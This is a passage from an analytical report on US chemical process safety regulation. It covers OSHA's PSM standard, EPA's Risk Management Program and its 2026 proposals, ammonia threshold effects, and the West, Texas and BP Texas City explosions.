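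OSHA's process safety management (PSM) standard exempts flammable liquids in ordinary unpressurised tanks if they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration. A depot with 30,000 tonnes of petrol would be an upper-tier site in Europe, but its operator would usually have no PSM duties for the storage tanks. The standard also exempts fuel that a workplace burns only for its own heating or vehicles, oil and gas drilling, remote sites that workers visit only occasionally, and retail facilities.

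### What the standard requires

PSM has fourteen elements. An employer must start by writing down how toxic and reactive each chemical is, the maximum amount it intends to hold, the safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the design of the equipment. It must also document that the equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA leaves details such as pipe thickness to the codes of engineering societies, which can update them even though OSHA's own text dates from 1992.

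The employer must then have a team carry out a process hazard analysis to work out what could go wrong. The team must include someone with experience of that process and someone who knows the method of analysis. One common method is the hazard and operability study, in which the team goes through the plant section by section and considers what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. The team must consider earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, human error, the position of buildings, and what would follow if the safeguards failed. Its estimate of the harm to workers need only be qualitative, so, as under Seveso III, there is no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations promptly and record how it did so. A team must renew the analysis at least every five years, and the employer must keep every version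 for the life of the process.

A poorly considered change to a plant between these reviews can make the analysis useless, so the standard requires *management of change*. Before altering chemicals, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will take and who has to authorise it. Replacing a worn valve counts as a change only if the new valve doesn't meet the same specification, for example because it is made of a steel the specification doesn't allow.

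*Mechanical integrity* covers tanks, pipes, relief valves, emergency shutdown systems, controls and pumps. The employer must inspect and test this equipment as often as manufacturers and good engineering practice recommend, and keep a record of each test. If equipment is outside its safe limits, the employer must repair it before using it again, or "in a safe and timely manner" while taking steps to keep the process safe. Equipment failure was the most common cause of the accidents that sites reported to EPA between 2004 and 2023. It started 1,468 (52%) of them, and human error started 1,181 (42%), according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

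Several elements deal with human error. The employer must write operating procedures and certify every year that they are current. It must retrain operators at least every three years, check contractors' safety records, issue a permit for any welding near the process, and review safety before a new or significantly modified plant starts up. Workers have a right to see the hazard analysis. The employer cannot use trade secrecy to keep information from the people who do the analysis or investigate an accident, but it can ask them to sign confidentiality agreements.

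The employer must start an investigation within 48 hours of any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The employer must then go over the findings with every worker whose job they affect.

Every three years the employer must certify that it has checked its own compliance. The audit needs only one person who knows the process, and that person may be an employee. The employer must keep the two most recent audit reports.

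An employer under PSM doesn't have to send these documents to OSHA, register, file a report or wait for approval. It does much of the analysis that goes into a Seveso safety report but keeps it in its own files, where OSHA sees it only if an inspector comes. This saves the agency money, and engineers may write more frankly when they don't expect an outsider to read the result. But it also makes null compliance easy, since the standard gives OSHA no list of the employers it covers and the agency can only estimate their number. PolicyRisk (2026) reports that OSHA's 2026 estimate was 8,970 employers, with about 2.3 million hours of paperwork a year among them, or roughly 250 hours each.

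### EPA's program levels

EPA's Risk Management Program fills part of that gap. It covers any site with more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance in one process, and for anhydrous ammonia the threshold is again 10,000 pounds. Since June 1999, the operator has had to send EPA a summary of the site's safety programme, called a risk management plan, and submit a new one at least every five years. These plans give EPA a register of covered sites, which listed 12,396 in 2014 and 11,510 in 2023. EPA doesn't have to approve a plan before the site can operate.

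The plan includes a worst-case analysis. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the largest single vessel or pipe loses its contents and calculates how far the gas could travel while still dangerous. The plan also covers the site's accident history and how the site will work with local emergency services, which are not always able to help. A 2023 survey found 2,554 active local emergency planning committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or whose status was unknown.

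How much more an operator must do depends on which of three levels each process belongs to.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which processes | No release with consequences beyond the site in the past five years, and no homes, schools or other public places within the worst-case distance | Any process not in Program 1 or 3 | Not eligible for Program 1, and either under PSM or in certain industries |
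| Plan sent to EPA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accident-prevention programme | Minimal | Simplified | Essentially the same as PSM |
| Management of change, start-up reviews, contractor rules, employee participation, welding permits | No | No | Yes |

A cold store that holds 12,000 pounds of ammonia, is far from any town and has no accidents on its record must file a plan, but its refrigeration system is in Program 1. If a school opens within the worst-case distance, the system loses that status even though nothing in the plant has changed. A leak that injured somebody beyond the fence would also end that status. Either way the system goes straight to Program 3, because a process with that much ammonia is also under PSM. EPA gives the operator six months to send in a new plan.

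EPA's program therefore combines a capability-based trigger with a harm-based one. The quantity of a substance determines whether a process is covered, and the process's surroundings and accident record then determine the extent of the operator's duties. Under Seveso, a site's tier does not depend on its surroundings or accident record.

A site's surroundings are a better guide to its potential harm than its accident record. The number of people living within reach of the gas is close to a direct measure of that harm, whereas accidents are so rare that a clean record means little. The 11,510 sites had 81 accidents in 2023, about seven per thousand sites. At that rate, a site five times as accident-prone as the average would still have about an 84% chance of going five years without an accident. An accident is much stronger evidence than the lack of one, so it makes sense that a bad record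 can move a process up from Program 1 but a good record can't take one out of the program.

### The rulemakings of 2026

EPA has repeatedly rewritten the duties in this program as administrations have changed. A 2017 rule added several duties, a 2019 rule removed most of them, and a 2024 rule restored many and added new ones. In February 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw or weaken much of the 2024 rule. The proposal would change the definition of a retail facility but not the threshold quantities or the three levels.

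The most expensive part of the 2024 rule requires oil refineries and chemical manufacturers in Program 3 to study whether they could use safer alternatives, such as a smaller amount of a dangerous substance or a milder replacement. Some of these plants must also put at least one practicable safeguard in place: those within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in a particular process, and those that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. The 2026 proposal would drop both requirements for existing plants. New Program 3 processes in any industry would need only the initial study. EPA estimates that the whole proposal would save firms a net $235–242 million a year, of which about $168 million is the cost of the safeguards.

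The proposal would also rely more on past harm. Under the 2024 rule, an operator in Program 2 or 3 must bring in an outside auditor after one accident. EPA now proposes either to abolish these audits or to keep them, for ten years, for sites with two accidents in five years. If accidents struck sites at random at the 2023 rate, about 400 of the 11,510 sites would have at least one in five years, and only about seven would have two. Real accidents cluster at some plants, so more sites than that would have two, but the audit requirement would still apply to very few.

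EPA mainly argues that accidents were already falling, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, so most sites must have had good prevention programmes before the 2024 rule. Because the number of registered sites also fell, the rate dropped slightly less, from about 12 to 7 per thousand sites. The agency adds that no specific data show that the new duties would reduce accidents. That is true but not very informative, since operators don't have to comply with most of them until 10 May 2027. New Jersey has long had a similar rule on safer alternatives. In 2019 EPA concluded from the state's record that such rules don't lower accident rates, but in 2022 it decided that the state's zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries were too few to support any conclusion. The later judgement seems statistically right to me, and it also means that New Jersey's data cannot justify the 2024 rule.

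*Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), an item in the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest, reports a recent rise of nearly 50% in hazardous releases that injured or killed people, which also appears to conflict with EPA's trend. Both figures could be right if they count different accidents. EPA's figure covers only registered sites, so it leaves out any site below the threshold.

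One of EPA's objections to the 2024 rule is more persuasive. The rule makes operators tell the agency why they declined certain recommendations from their own hazard analysis, such as those on floods or power cuts. EPA now argues that teams would respond by not writing their ideas down as recommendations. Ramakrishnan objected to liability on similar grounds. But outsiders can't question a bad decision if they never learn which recommendations the firm rejected.

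EPA extended the public comment period to 11 May 2026. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). OSHA is moving more slowly. Its July 2026 agenda lists a revision of PSM as a long-term action, meaning it expects to take no regulatory step within 12 months, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026). EPA defends its proposal partly as a way to bring its rules back into line with PSM, which OSHA has not revised since 1992.

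### Ammonia and the 10,000-pound line

Meat plants, dairies and cold stores often use ammonia as a refrigerant because it is cheap and absorbs a lot of heat. Liquid ammonia circulates in a closed loop. It evaporates in the cold room and takes up heat, then a compressor and a condenser turn it back into liquid and release the heat outside. Engineers call the total amount of ammonia in the loop the charge. Ammonia gas burns the eyes and lungs and can kill, so a large leak endangers workers and sometimes people nearby.

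A firm whose design needs 12,000 pounds of ammonia can get below 10,000 by choosing equipment that holds less liquid, or by keeping the ammonia in the machine room and pumping a safer fluid, such as carbon dioxide or brine, through the rest of the building. Dividing the plant into smaller systems also works if they count as separate processes under OSHA's definition.

Under the standard, interconnected vessels count as one process, and so do separate vessels placed so that the chemical in them "could be involved in a potential release". A firm's two ammonia systems of 6,000 pounds each would therefore count as one 12,000-pound process if they were connected or placed this way.

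| Arrangement | Quantity that counts | Under PSM? |
|---|---|---|
| A pipe joins the two systems | 12,000 pounds | Yes |
| No pipe joins them, but they share a machine room where a fire or burst in one could break open the other | 12,000 pounds | Yes |
| No pipe joins them, and they are in buildings too far apart for one release to involve the other | 6,000 and 6,000 pounds | No |

On a plain reading, shutting a valve in the pipe between the systems would not separate them, because the vessels would still be interconnected. The standard gives no minimum distance between separate systems, so the employer decides whether they are far enough apart. It saves money by deciding that they are, though an inspector may disagree.

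Engineers usually estimate a system's ammonia charge from the volumes of its pipes and vessels and the amount of liquid they expect in each, because nobody can weigh the ammonia in a working system. If a firm calculates 9,800 pounds and the true figure is 5% higher, the system holds 10,290 pounds and should be covered by PSM. A firm therefore has a reason to recheck its assumptions if its estimate is just over 10,000 pounds and to leave them alone if it is just under.

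### When staying under the line makes people safer

A nonbinding appendix to OSHA's standard suggests that small businesses order smaller shipments and keep their stocks below the threshold quantity. If they can't, it suggests storing the stock in several places on the site, far enough apart that a release in one won't cause a release in another. So a firm that gets below the threshold by holding less is often doing what OSHA hoped for, not gaming the threshold.

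But a firm below the threshold also loses the duties that made an accident less likely. In Shavell's formula from the opening section, p is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. Assume that h is proportional to the charge. If a firm cuts its charge from 12,000 pounds to 1,000, p would have to rise twelvefold before people were worse off, and few lapses in maintenance could cause that. If the firm trims its charge from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, h falls by about 6%, and a rise of about 6% in p cancels the gain. Dropping the five-yearly hazard analysis, the management of change rules and the audits could easily raise p by more than that. A firm that keeps its safety programme anyway gets the benefit of the smaller charge without the added risk.

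Splitting a system is harder to judge, because it halves the largest possible leak but roughly doubles the chance of having one. If one system of 12,000 pounds has a chance p of losing its whole charge in a year, the expected loss is 12,000p pounds. Two systems of 6,000 pounds, each with the same chance of failing, have the same expected loss, 2 × 6,000p. Splitting makes the neighbours safer if a leak of 12,000 pounds would reach them and one of 6,000 would not. It does less for the workers, who now have two machine rooms where a leak could happen. If the firm also drops its safety programme because each half is exempt, the expected loss goes up.

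Reducing the ammonia charge in a refrigeration system also doesn't add road deliveries, as shrinking a chlorine store can, because the loop reuses the same ammonia for years.

### Evidence of bunching

Economists look for threshold gaming by counting firms on either side of the threshold. If firms react to it, there will be more just below it and fewer just above it than a smooth distribution of sizes would predict, a pattern called bunching. Economists have found bunching under a different part of the Clean Air Act, which puts heavier duties on plants that emit more than a set amount of pollution. Many large firms shrink to avoid those duties, and enforcement is noticeably stricter against plants above the threshold.

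There seems to be no published study of this kind for ammonia charges or for PSM thresholds in general, and the federal registers are poorly suited to one. Employers don't register under PSM, and EPA's register contains only sites above the threshold, so a researcher could look for a gap just above 10,000 pounds but not for a cluster of sites just below it. Better data probably exist, because a separate federal law requires sites to report much smaller stocks of ammonia to state and local authorities.

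The closest thing to a measurement is a count of the sites that left EPA's program. An operator whose stock falls below the threshold must deregister within six months if it has no other covered process, and the form has a field for the reason. Commenters on an earlier EPA proposal tallied the reasons EPA had received by October 2016.

| Reason for leaving | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer used any regulated substance | 1,998 | 27% |
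| Closed | 1,888 | 25% |
| Reduced stock below the threshold | 1,215 | 16% |
| Other | 934 | 12% |
| Left blank | 1,470 | 20% |

About 1,200 sites in 17 years, or some 70 a year, is a real response in a program of about 12,000 sites, but the count doesn't show how much of it was gaming. The form did not record whether a site went from 11,000 pounds to 9,900 or to 500, whether it had split a system in two, or whether the rule had anything to do with the decision. A firm that lost customers and needed less cooling would tick the same box. The count also leaves out firms that designed their plants to stay under the threshold from the start, since they never registered.

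Some operators leave the program without telling EPA. The Congressional Research Service (CRS 2020) searched EPA's December 2019 database and warned that it couldn't tell why some plans were out of date. The operators might have been breaking the rules, or they might have closed or dropped below the threshold without reporting it. This is another case of null compliance, and it occurs even though EPA, unlike OSHA, has a register.

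EPA's 2026 proposal would add optional questions to the deregistration form about any safer technology the site had adopted. The answers could show how firms reduce their stocks. They would probably be little help in detecting gaming, because a firm that had only moved some ammonia to another building would have no reason to report it.

### Duties below the line

A firm with 9,900 pounds of ammonia still has duties under federal law. OSHA's general duty clause, in the 1970 act that created the agency, requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. EPA's general duty clause, in the Clean Air Act, requires owners and operators of sites with extremely hazardous substances to identify hazards, take steps to prevent releases, and limit the consequences of any that occur. Neither clause has a threshold quantity, so both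 are capability-based rules in the strict sense.

In practice, the general duty clauses are weaker than PSM. To penalise an employer under its clause, OSHA must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Under PSM, a missing hazard analysis is itself a violation. Industry codes for ammonia refrigeration make a breach of the general duty easier to prove because they are good evidence of what the industry recognises, but regulators still have to build a case for each site.

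Inspectors also have no list of sites to visit under these clauses, because firms below the threshold file no risk management plan. The agencies are most likely to hear of such a firm when a worker complains or after a leak. The duty applies before any harm, but it works much like a harm-based rule because the agencies enforce it mainly once something has gone wrong.

The 2026 proposals would leave most of this in place. EPA's proposal would not change the scope of its general duty clause. OSHA has proposed to limit how its own clause applies to "inherently risky professional activities", with public hearings starting in August 2026, but running a cold store is unlikely to count as one.

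## The West, Texas explosion: operators who classify themselves

A firm can also escape supervision while holding far more than a threshold quantity. The West Fertilizer Company blended and sold fertiliser in West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. On the evening of 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at its site, and about 20 minutes after the first emergency call, part of its ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people, and damaged more than 150 buildings beyond the site, including three schools and a 145-bed nursing home. These figures come from *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

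Ammonium nitrate doesn't burn by itself, but it makes other fires fiercer and can explode if it gets hot in a confined space or mixes with certain contaminants. The company kept 40 to 60 tons (of 2,000 pounds each) in plywood bins inside a wooden building, and another 100 tons in a railcar outside. About 30 tons detonated. When the Board reported in January 2016, investigators were still considering faulty wiring, a golf cart and arson as causes of the fire. That May the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that someone had set the fire deliberately.

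The explosion caused about $230 million in insured losses. The company had $1 million of insurance and filed for bankruptcy, so it fits Shavell's model of a judgment-proof firm almost exactly. Monitoring by its insurers didn't make up for this. One had dropped the company for failing to fix safety problems, and the next doesn't appear to have inspected the site.

Capability-based rules should have worked better, since the stock of ammonium nitrate was large, easy to count and close to a school. Several federal rules dealt with ammonium nitrate or the 34,000 pounds of ammonia the company also held.

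| Rule | Substance | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's PSM standard | Ammonium nitrate | Not on the list |
| OSHA's PSM standard | Ammonia | The company was exempt as a retailer |
| EPA's Risk Management Program | Ammonium nitrate | Not on the list |
| EPA's Risk Management Program | Ammonia | The company's plan left out fire and explosion |
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) | Ammonium nitrate | The company had not filed the form |
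| OSHA's storage rule for ammonium nitrate | Ammonium nitrate | The company knew little about it, and OSHA had last inspected in 1985 |
| Inventory reports to state and local authorities | Both | County officials thought the company's stock was exempt |

### A hazard missing from the lists

When OSHA chose reactive chemicals for the PSM list, it included only those that the National Fire Protection Association, a standards body, rated 3 or 4, the two highest ratings. Ammonium nitrate was rated 3, but OSHA left it off. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up, citing limited resources and other priorities. EPA considered reactive chemicals for its own list in the early 1990s but put them off because it lacked a technical basis for predicting their effects beyond a site's boundary.

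Nobody at West misclassified anything under these two rules. An honest, expert operator would also have concluded that the ammonium nitrate triggered no duties under either.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had warned about such gaps eleven years earlier. Its *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) examined 167 serious accidents over about two decades in which a chemical reaction ran out of control. The accidents killed 108 people, and more than half involved chemicals that OSHA's and EPA's process safety rules did not cover. When it released the study, the Board noted that OSHA's PSM standard listed 137 chemicals, only 38 of which were considered highly reactive, while industry commonly used thousands.

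The share of accidents outside the rules is weaker evidence against lists than it sounds, since a short list and a class of flammable substances account for nearly half of the accidents. The study's better argument is that a list of single substances will miss dangerous combinations, because whether a substance reacts violently often depends on what it touches and how hot it gets. The Board therefore called lists inadequate for reactive hazards, as the trade magazine ISHN reported, and asked both agencies to also cover hazardous combinations and conditions.

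West fits both accounts. The Board thinks contamination from the burning wooden bins helped set off the ammonium nitrate, and a list of substances doesn't cover that kind of interaction. But ammonium nitrate met OSHA's own criterion for listing, and adding it to the list would have brought it under the standard, though the company would still have had its retail exemption.

A listed substance also needs a sensible threshold. Canada requires a risk assessment and an emergency plan from sites with 22 tons or more of ammonium nitrate, according to *Chemical Safety* (2014), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). That rule would have covered West. The European rule, Seveso III, would probably have missed it, because its lower tier for ordinary fertiliser-grade material starts at 1,250 tonnes and West had at most about 145 tonnes, railcar included. GAO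 also reports that less than 6 tons exploded in a French barn in 2003, injuring 23 people.

### The retail exemption

The company held more than three times the threshold quantity of ammonia, which was on the PSM list. But the standard exempts "retail facilities" without defining them. When OSHA wrote the standard, it gave a petrol station as its example and had in mind businesses that sell in small containers. In later letters to firms, it accepted a much looser test, which exempted a business if more than half its income came from direct sales to end users. Farmers who buy ammonia by the ton are end users, and West sold mostly to farmers.

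The exemption also lowered the company's duties to EPA. A site under PSM would normally have been in Program 3, the strictest of EPA's three levels, but this one was in Program 2. The company filed a risk management plan for the ammonia, and the 2011 version listed toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards.

A similar phrase in another federal law helped keep West out of the county's emergency plan. Sites must report large stocks of hazardous chemicals to state and local authorities each year, but fertiliser that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer is exempt. EPA says the exemption doesn't cover chemicals a retailer blends, as West did, but the county's planning committee believed both of the company's chemicals were exempt and said the state had agreed. The ammonia should still have put the site in the plan, because the exemption doesn't apply to emergency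 planning for extremely hazardous substances.

If PSM had applied to the ammonia, it might have prevented the explosion, though only through several steps. The Board argues that a hazard analysis would probably have shown how close the ammonia tanks were to the ammonium nitrate, and might have led the company to learn that its fertiliser could detonate. But the company had already done a hazard review of its ammonia for EPA without considering fire. The absence of ammonium nitrate from the list probably contributed more to the deaths.

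In July 2015 OSHA issued a memorandum that withdrew the 50% test. Only businesses that federal industry codes class as retail trade, which sell small quantities to the general public, would now be exempt. The fertiliser industry thought this would bring more than 3,800 sites under OSHA's rule, and Quarles & Brady's *Recent OSHA PSM Decision Places the EPA's RMP Rule on Shaky Ground* put the number at about 4,800. EPA was planning to move the same sites to its strictest level.

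Two trade associations, the Agricultural Retailers Association and the Fertilizer Institute, challenged the memorandum in court. While the case was pending, OSHA started work on a revision of PSM that might have written the narrow reading into the standard, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *28(j) Letter* (2016) to the court.

On 23 September 2016 a federal appeals court struck the memorandum down because OSHA had issued it without the notice and public comment required for a standard. The judges held that an OSHA action is a "standard" if it corrects a particular hazard, but not if it adjusts how the agency detects or punishes violations, according to the summary in Justia's *Agricultural Retailers Assoc. v. Dept. of Labor* (2016). Occupational Health & Safety's *DC Circuit's Process Safety Decision a Setback for OSHA* (2016) reports that the judges cited OSHA's own statement that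 the memorandum would help "prevent incidents like the West Fertilizer explosion" as evidence against the agency.

The court objected only to the procedure, so OSHA was free to try again with a proper rulemaking. It has not changed the standard, and the 50% test is back. OSHA could not use a memorandum to tighten an exemption it had loosened through letters. An agency that answers firms' questions about whether a rule covers them should therefore expect a lenient answer to be very hard to reverse.

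### The form the company did not file in time

CFATS was a security programme that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started in 2007 to stop terrorists from attacking chemical sites or stealing from them. DHS listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. A site that reached a threshold had to report what it held in an online form called a Top-Screen. DHS then decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers. High-risk sites had to submit a vulnerability assessment and a security plan, and DHS inspected them. By September 2015 DHS had received more than 50,000 forms and was supervising 3,182 high-risk sites.

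This design requires less of the firm than Seveso III or PSM does. The firm only counts and reports, and officials do the classifying. But the process can't start until the firm sends the form.

West Fertilizer did not report its ammonium nitrate to DHS until after the explosion, and DHS did not know about it. The company had up to 120,000 pounds, about 60 times the 2,000-pound reporting threshold. A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2013), an insurance news site, said 1,350 times, but it used the previous year's stock and a 400-pound threshold, which GAO says is for a type more common in explosives. That stock was 270 times the 2,000-pound threshold. A small operator reading the same table could also pick the wrong threshold.

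The evidence suggests that the company didn't know the rule, and there is little sign that it was hiding. In 2006, EPA cited it for failing to refile its ammonia plan and Texas cited it for lacking an air permit, and it fixed both problems. It also reported its ammonium nitrate to the state and the county on its 2012 inventory form, which a company trying to avoid regulators probably wouldn't have done.

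Since 1971, OSHA has had safety requirements for sites that store more than 1,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate, but it put them in the middle of a standard titled "Explosives and Blasting Agents". The Fertilizer Institute told EPA in 1997 that the rule didn't apply to sites without explosives. The Board says this was wrong. It found 19 earlier inspections that led to citations under the rule, but none between 1999 and the explosion. After the explosion, OSHA cited West Fertilizer for nine serious violations of the rule. Full compliance might still not have prevented the explosion, because the rule allowed bins made of treated wood.

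The company sent in its form after the explosion, when DHS told it to. DHS did not cite or penalise the company for failing to file earlier.

### Finding the firms that did not report

DHS could have found the West facility by comparing its own records with another agency's. The company had been on EPA's register for ammonia since 1999, and DHS had used EPA's list of chemicals when it drew up its own. Texas officials also had the company's inventory form, but states don't routinely share these forms with federal agencies. In 2014 GAO reported that at least 1,300 sites had told DHS they had ammonium nitrate, but that nobody knew how many sites had the chemical in total.

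In August 2013, President Obama ordered the agencies to share more information, and DHS began matching its records against those of EPA and some states. Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a specialist blog, reports the results.

| Outcome | Sites |
|---|---|
| Contacted as possible non-filers | just over 3,000 |
| Had already filed, apparently under another name or address | more than 1,500 |
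| Exempt | more than 300 |
| Filed for the first time | just over 1,000 |

About one letter in three reached a site that should have reported but hadn't, so West was far from the only one. Half of the letters, though, went to firms that had done nothing wrong, because the agencies had no common way of identifying a site.

CISA, the part of DHS that came to run the programme, reports in its outreach plan for 2019 that it compared 16 databases with its forms and identified another 439 possible sites. A similar exercise at EPA found fewer. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017) compared three of the agency's own programmes, found some facilities that may have failed to file risk management plans, and warned that such work can take a lot of staff time.

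Record matching finds only firms that have reported to at least one agency, and PSM has no register to match against. The comparisons also help the public little when agencies keep the results secret. E&E News reported that EPA had used DHS data to find two plants missing from its own programme, but the plants' names remained unknown.

### The end of CFATS

Congress had to renew the CFATS programme periodically, and it let the programme's authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage just before the Senate's summer break, Axios (2023) reported. Since the authority expired, CISA has had no power to require reports, inspect sites or enforce security plans, according to its *Actions to Improve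 Chemical Facility Safety and Security*.

In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* described the programme as still discontinued, with high-risk sites now responsible for finding and reducing their own security risks. The number of CISA staff working on chemicals fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The sites particularly miss the programme's checks of their workers against the terrorist watchlist, which private firms can't do.

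A company like West would therefore have no form to send to DHS today, and the old records become less accurate every year. Liability has an advantage over regulation here, since the right to sue after an explosion doesn't lapse if one senator blocks a renewal.

### What self-classification needs

Self-classification needs a register that officials can check against other records. Giving each site one number across all agencies would have prevented many of the 1,500 mistaken letters. The register should also include firms that think they are exempt. West did not have to file anything to use the retail exemption. If firms over a threshold had been required to claim an exemption on a short form, OSHA would have had a list of several thousand fertiliser dealers, and somebody might have questioned whether they were really retailers.

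Firms must also face a penalty for not filing. A firm that knows the rule will compare the cost of filing with the fine multiplied by its chance of being caught. For West, both the fine and the chance were close to zero. However, heavy fines for late filing would discourage firms from coming forward. A reasonable compromise is to forgive firms that file before an official contacts them and fine those that ignore the official's letter.

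A fine cannot deter a firm that has never heard of the rule, so somebody has to look for the firms that did not file. This probably mattered most in West's case. The owners fixed problems when officials pointed them out, and one letter from DHS would probably have got them to file. It is less certain that filing would have got the fertiliser out of its wooden bins. CFATS inspectors checked security, though the Board thinks they might have noticed how the company stored the fertiliser and prompted it to change.

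## The Texas City refinery explosion: inspection and penalties

The rules covered BP's refinery at Texas City, whereas few of the rules that should have covered West Fertilizer did so in practice. The refinery was the third-largest in the United States. It was plainly subject to PSM, and BP had filed a risk management plan with EPA. The plan's worst case was a release of hydrogen fluoride that could harm people up to 25 miles away, an area with 550,000 residents.

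On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol overfilled a distillation tower. At 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, while the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves opened, and liquid ran into a drum and shot out of its stack, which had no flare to burn it off. The vapour ignited at 1:20. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All the dead were in or near office trailers close to the drum.

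### Ticked boxes

BP had the documents that the process safety management (PSM) standard requires, but many of them were worthless. Staff had marked a study of where to put the trailers as complete without analysing the danger. They had also certified an outdated start-up procedure as current and recorded overfilling the tower as something that could not credibly happen.

Because the hazard analysis left out overfilling, BP did not class the tower's level instruments as critical, so it did not prioritize their maintenance. One of them gave the operators misleading readings on the day of the explosion. PSM also required a study of the unit's pressure relief system, which BP had failed for years to finish.

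Managers had plenty of warning. Accidents at the refinery had killed 23 people in the previous 30 years, three of them in 2004. An internal audit in 2003 described the plant's condition as poor. BP's executives still told the refinery to cut its 2005 capital spending by 25%, after ordering a cut of the same size in 1999. They were reassured by the site's rate of recorded injuries, which was a third of the industry average, but most recorded injuries are falls and similar mishaps, which a plant can prevent even while its relief valves deteriorate.

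### Nine planned inspections in ten years

OSHA made a similar mistake by sending its inspectors mainly to workplaces with high injury rates, which steered them away from refineries. It did this even though, after an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, it had told the president that it would start to consider the risk of catastrophe when setting priorities.

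In 1992 OSHA chose a long, comprehensive type of inspection as its main way of enforcing PSM. From 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors did nine planned inspections of this type in target industries with about 2,800 sites, none of them at refineries. States that run their own workplace-safety agencies did 48, including six at refineries. Federal inspectors did another 77 inspections after accidents, complaints or referrals, but these were usually shorter and narrower.

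OSHA made one planned process-safety inspection at the Texas City refinery in 20 years, in 1998. In that time, at least ten people died in accidents there, and OSHA collected $77,860 in fines. According to CBS News, OSHA's enforcement director, Richard Fairfax, responded that the agency had worked hard to send its resources where it thought they were needed.

The Board compared this with Britain, which at the time applied Seveso's fixed inspection intervals. Britain had 105 inspectors for major-hazard sites, most of them engineers and scientists, and a mixed team of specialists spent 80 to 150 days a year on each of its nine refineries. Contra Costa County in California, which has its own safety ordinance, had five engineers for 48 sites and visited each every three years.

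### What a thorough inspection involves

If a worker complains about a missing guard rail, an inspector normally checks the guard rail and leaves. OSHA's average inspection takes about 25 hours. A full process-safety inspection of a refinery takes about 1,000 hours, according to a presentation by the agency's deputy head (Barab 2012, *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs*).

OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007), which set up a national round of refinery inspections after Texas City, requires team leaders to have experience with chemical-industry safety or with leading large inspections, plus an advanced course in process safety. Less qualified inspectors are limited to checking matters such as training records and welding permits.

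The team picks one or more units of the refinery and works through two lists of questions. The first is public and includes questions on relief systems, drums like the one at Texas City, and the placement of trailers. OSHA keeps the second list secret and changes it every few weeks so that refineries can't prepare for it. For each question, the inspectors read the documents, interview staff, and check what has actually happened in the plant. OSHA told them to concentrate on that last step because it had found that refineries and large chemical plants had "extensive written documentation" but often did not follow it.

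A complaint about PSM could lead to a full inspection if the refinery had not yet had one and enough staff were free. OSHA excluded refineries in its voluntary programmes, which reward employers with good safety systems and low injury rates, even though Texas City had shown that a low injury rate was a poor reason to skip a refinery.

### How OSHA calculated the fines

A violation is "wilful" if the employer knew of it and either deliberately disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to safety. The maximum fine for a wilful violation was then $70,000. OSHA usually groups similar violations together, but in the worst cases it can fine each instance separately, as it did with BP.

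| Citations | Calculation | Proposed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: 303 wilful, 29 lesser | Close to $70,000 for each wilful violation | $21.4 million | $21.4 million |
| 2009: 270 failures to correct earlier violations | $7,000 a day for 30 days, each | $56.7 million | $50.6 million |
| 2009: 439 new wilful violations | $70,000 each | $30.7 million | $13.0 million, for 409 of them |

The counts for 2005 come from a Department of Energy safety advisory (2006). EHS Today's *BP to Pay $21.4 Million OSHA Fine for Fatal Texas Explosion* (2005) reported that more than half of BP's fine, over $10 million, was for electrical equipment that could set off an explosion.

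BP settled in 2005 by promising to hire an independent auditor and carry out all the auditor's feasible recommendations. It had four years to correct the faults. OSHA then spent six months inspecting the refinery and concluded that hundreds of hazards remained. The refinery's manager defended its safety work as "among the most strenuous and comprehensive that the refining industry has ever seen", according to Claims Journal's *BP Refinery in Texas Hit with Record $87 Million Fine* (2009).

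BP paid the full $50.6 million fine for uncorrected faults. OSHA had reduced it from $56.7 million because a clerical error had led it to count 29 violations twice, as it explained in *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010). Of the 439 new violations, BP accepted only 57 as wilful in the 2012 settlement, according to OSHA's announcement, *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*. OSHA withdrew 110 after BP produced documents showing that the equipment met good practice, was out of use or was outside the standard. Thirty remained in dispute.

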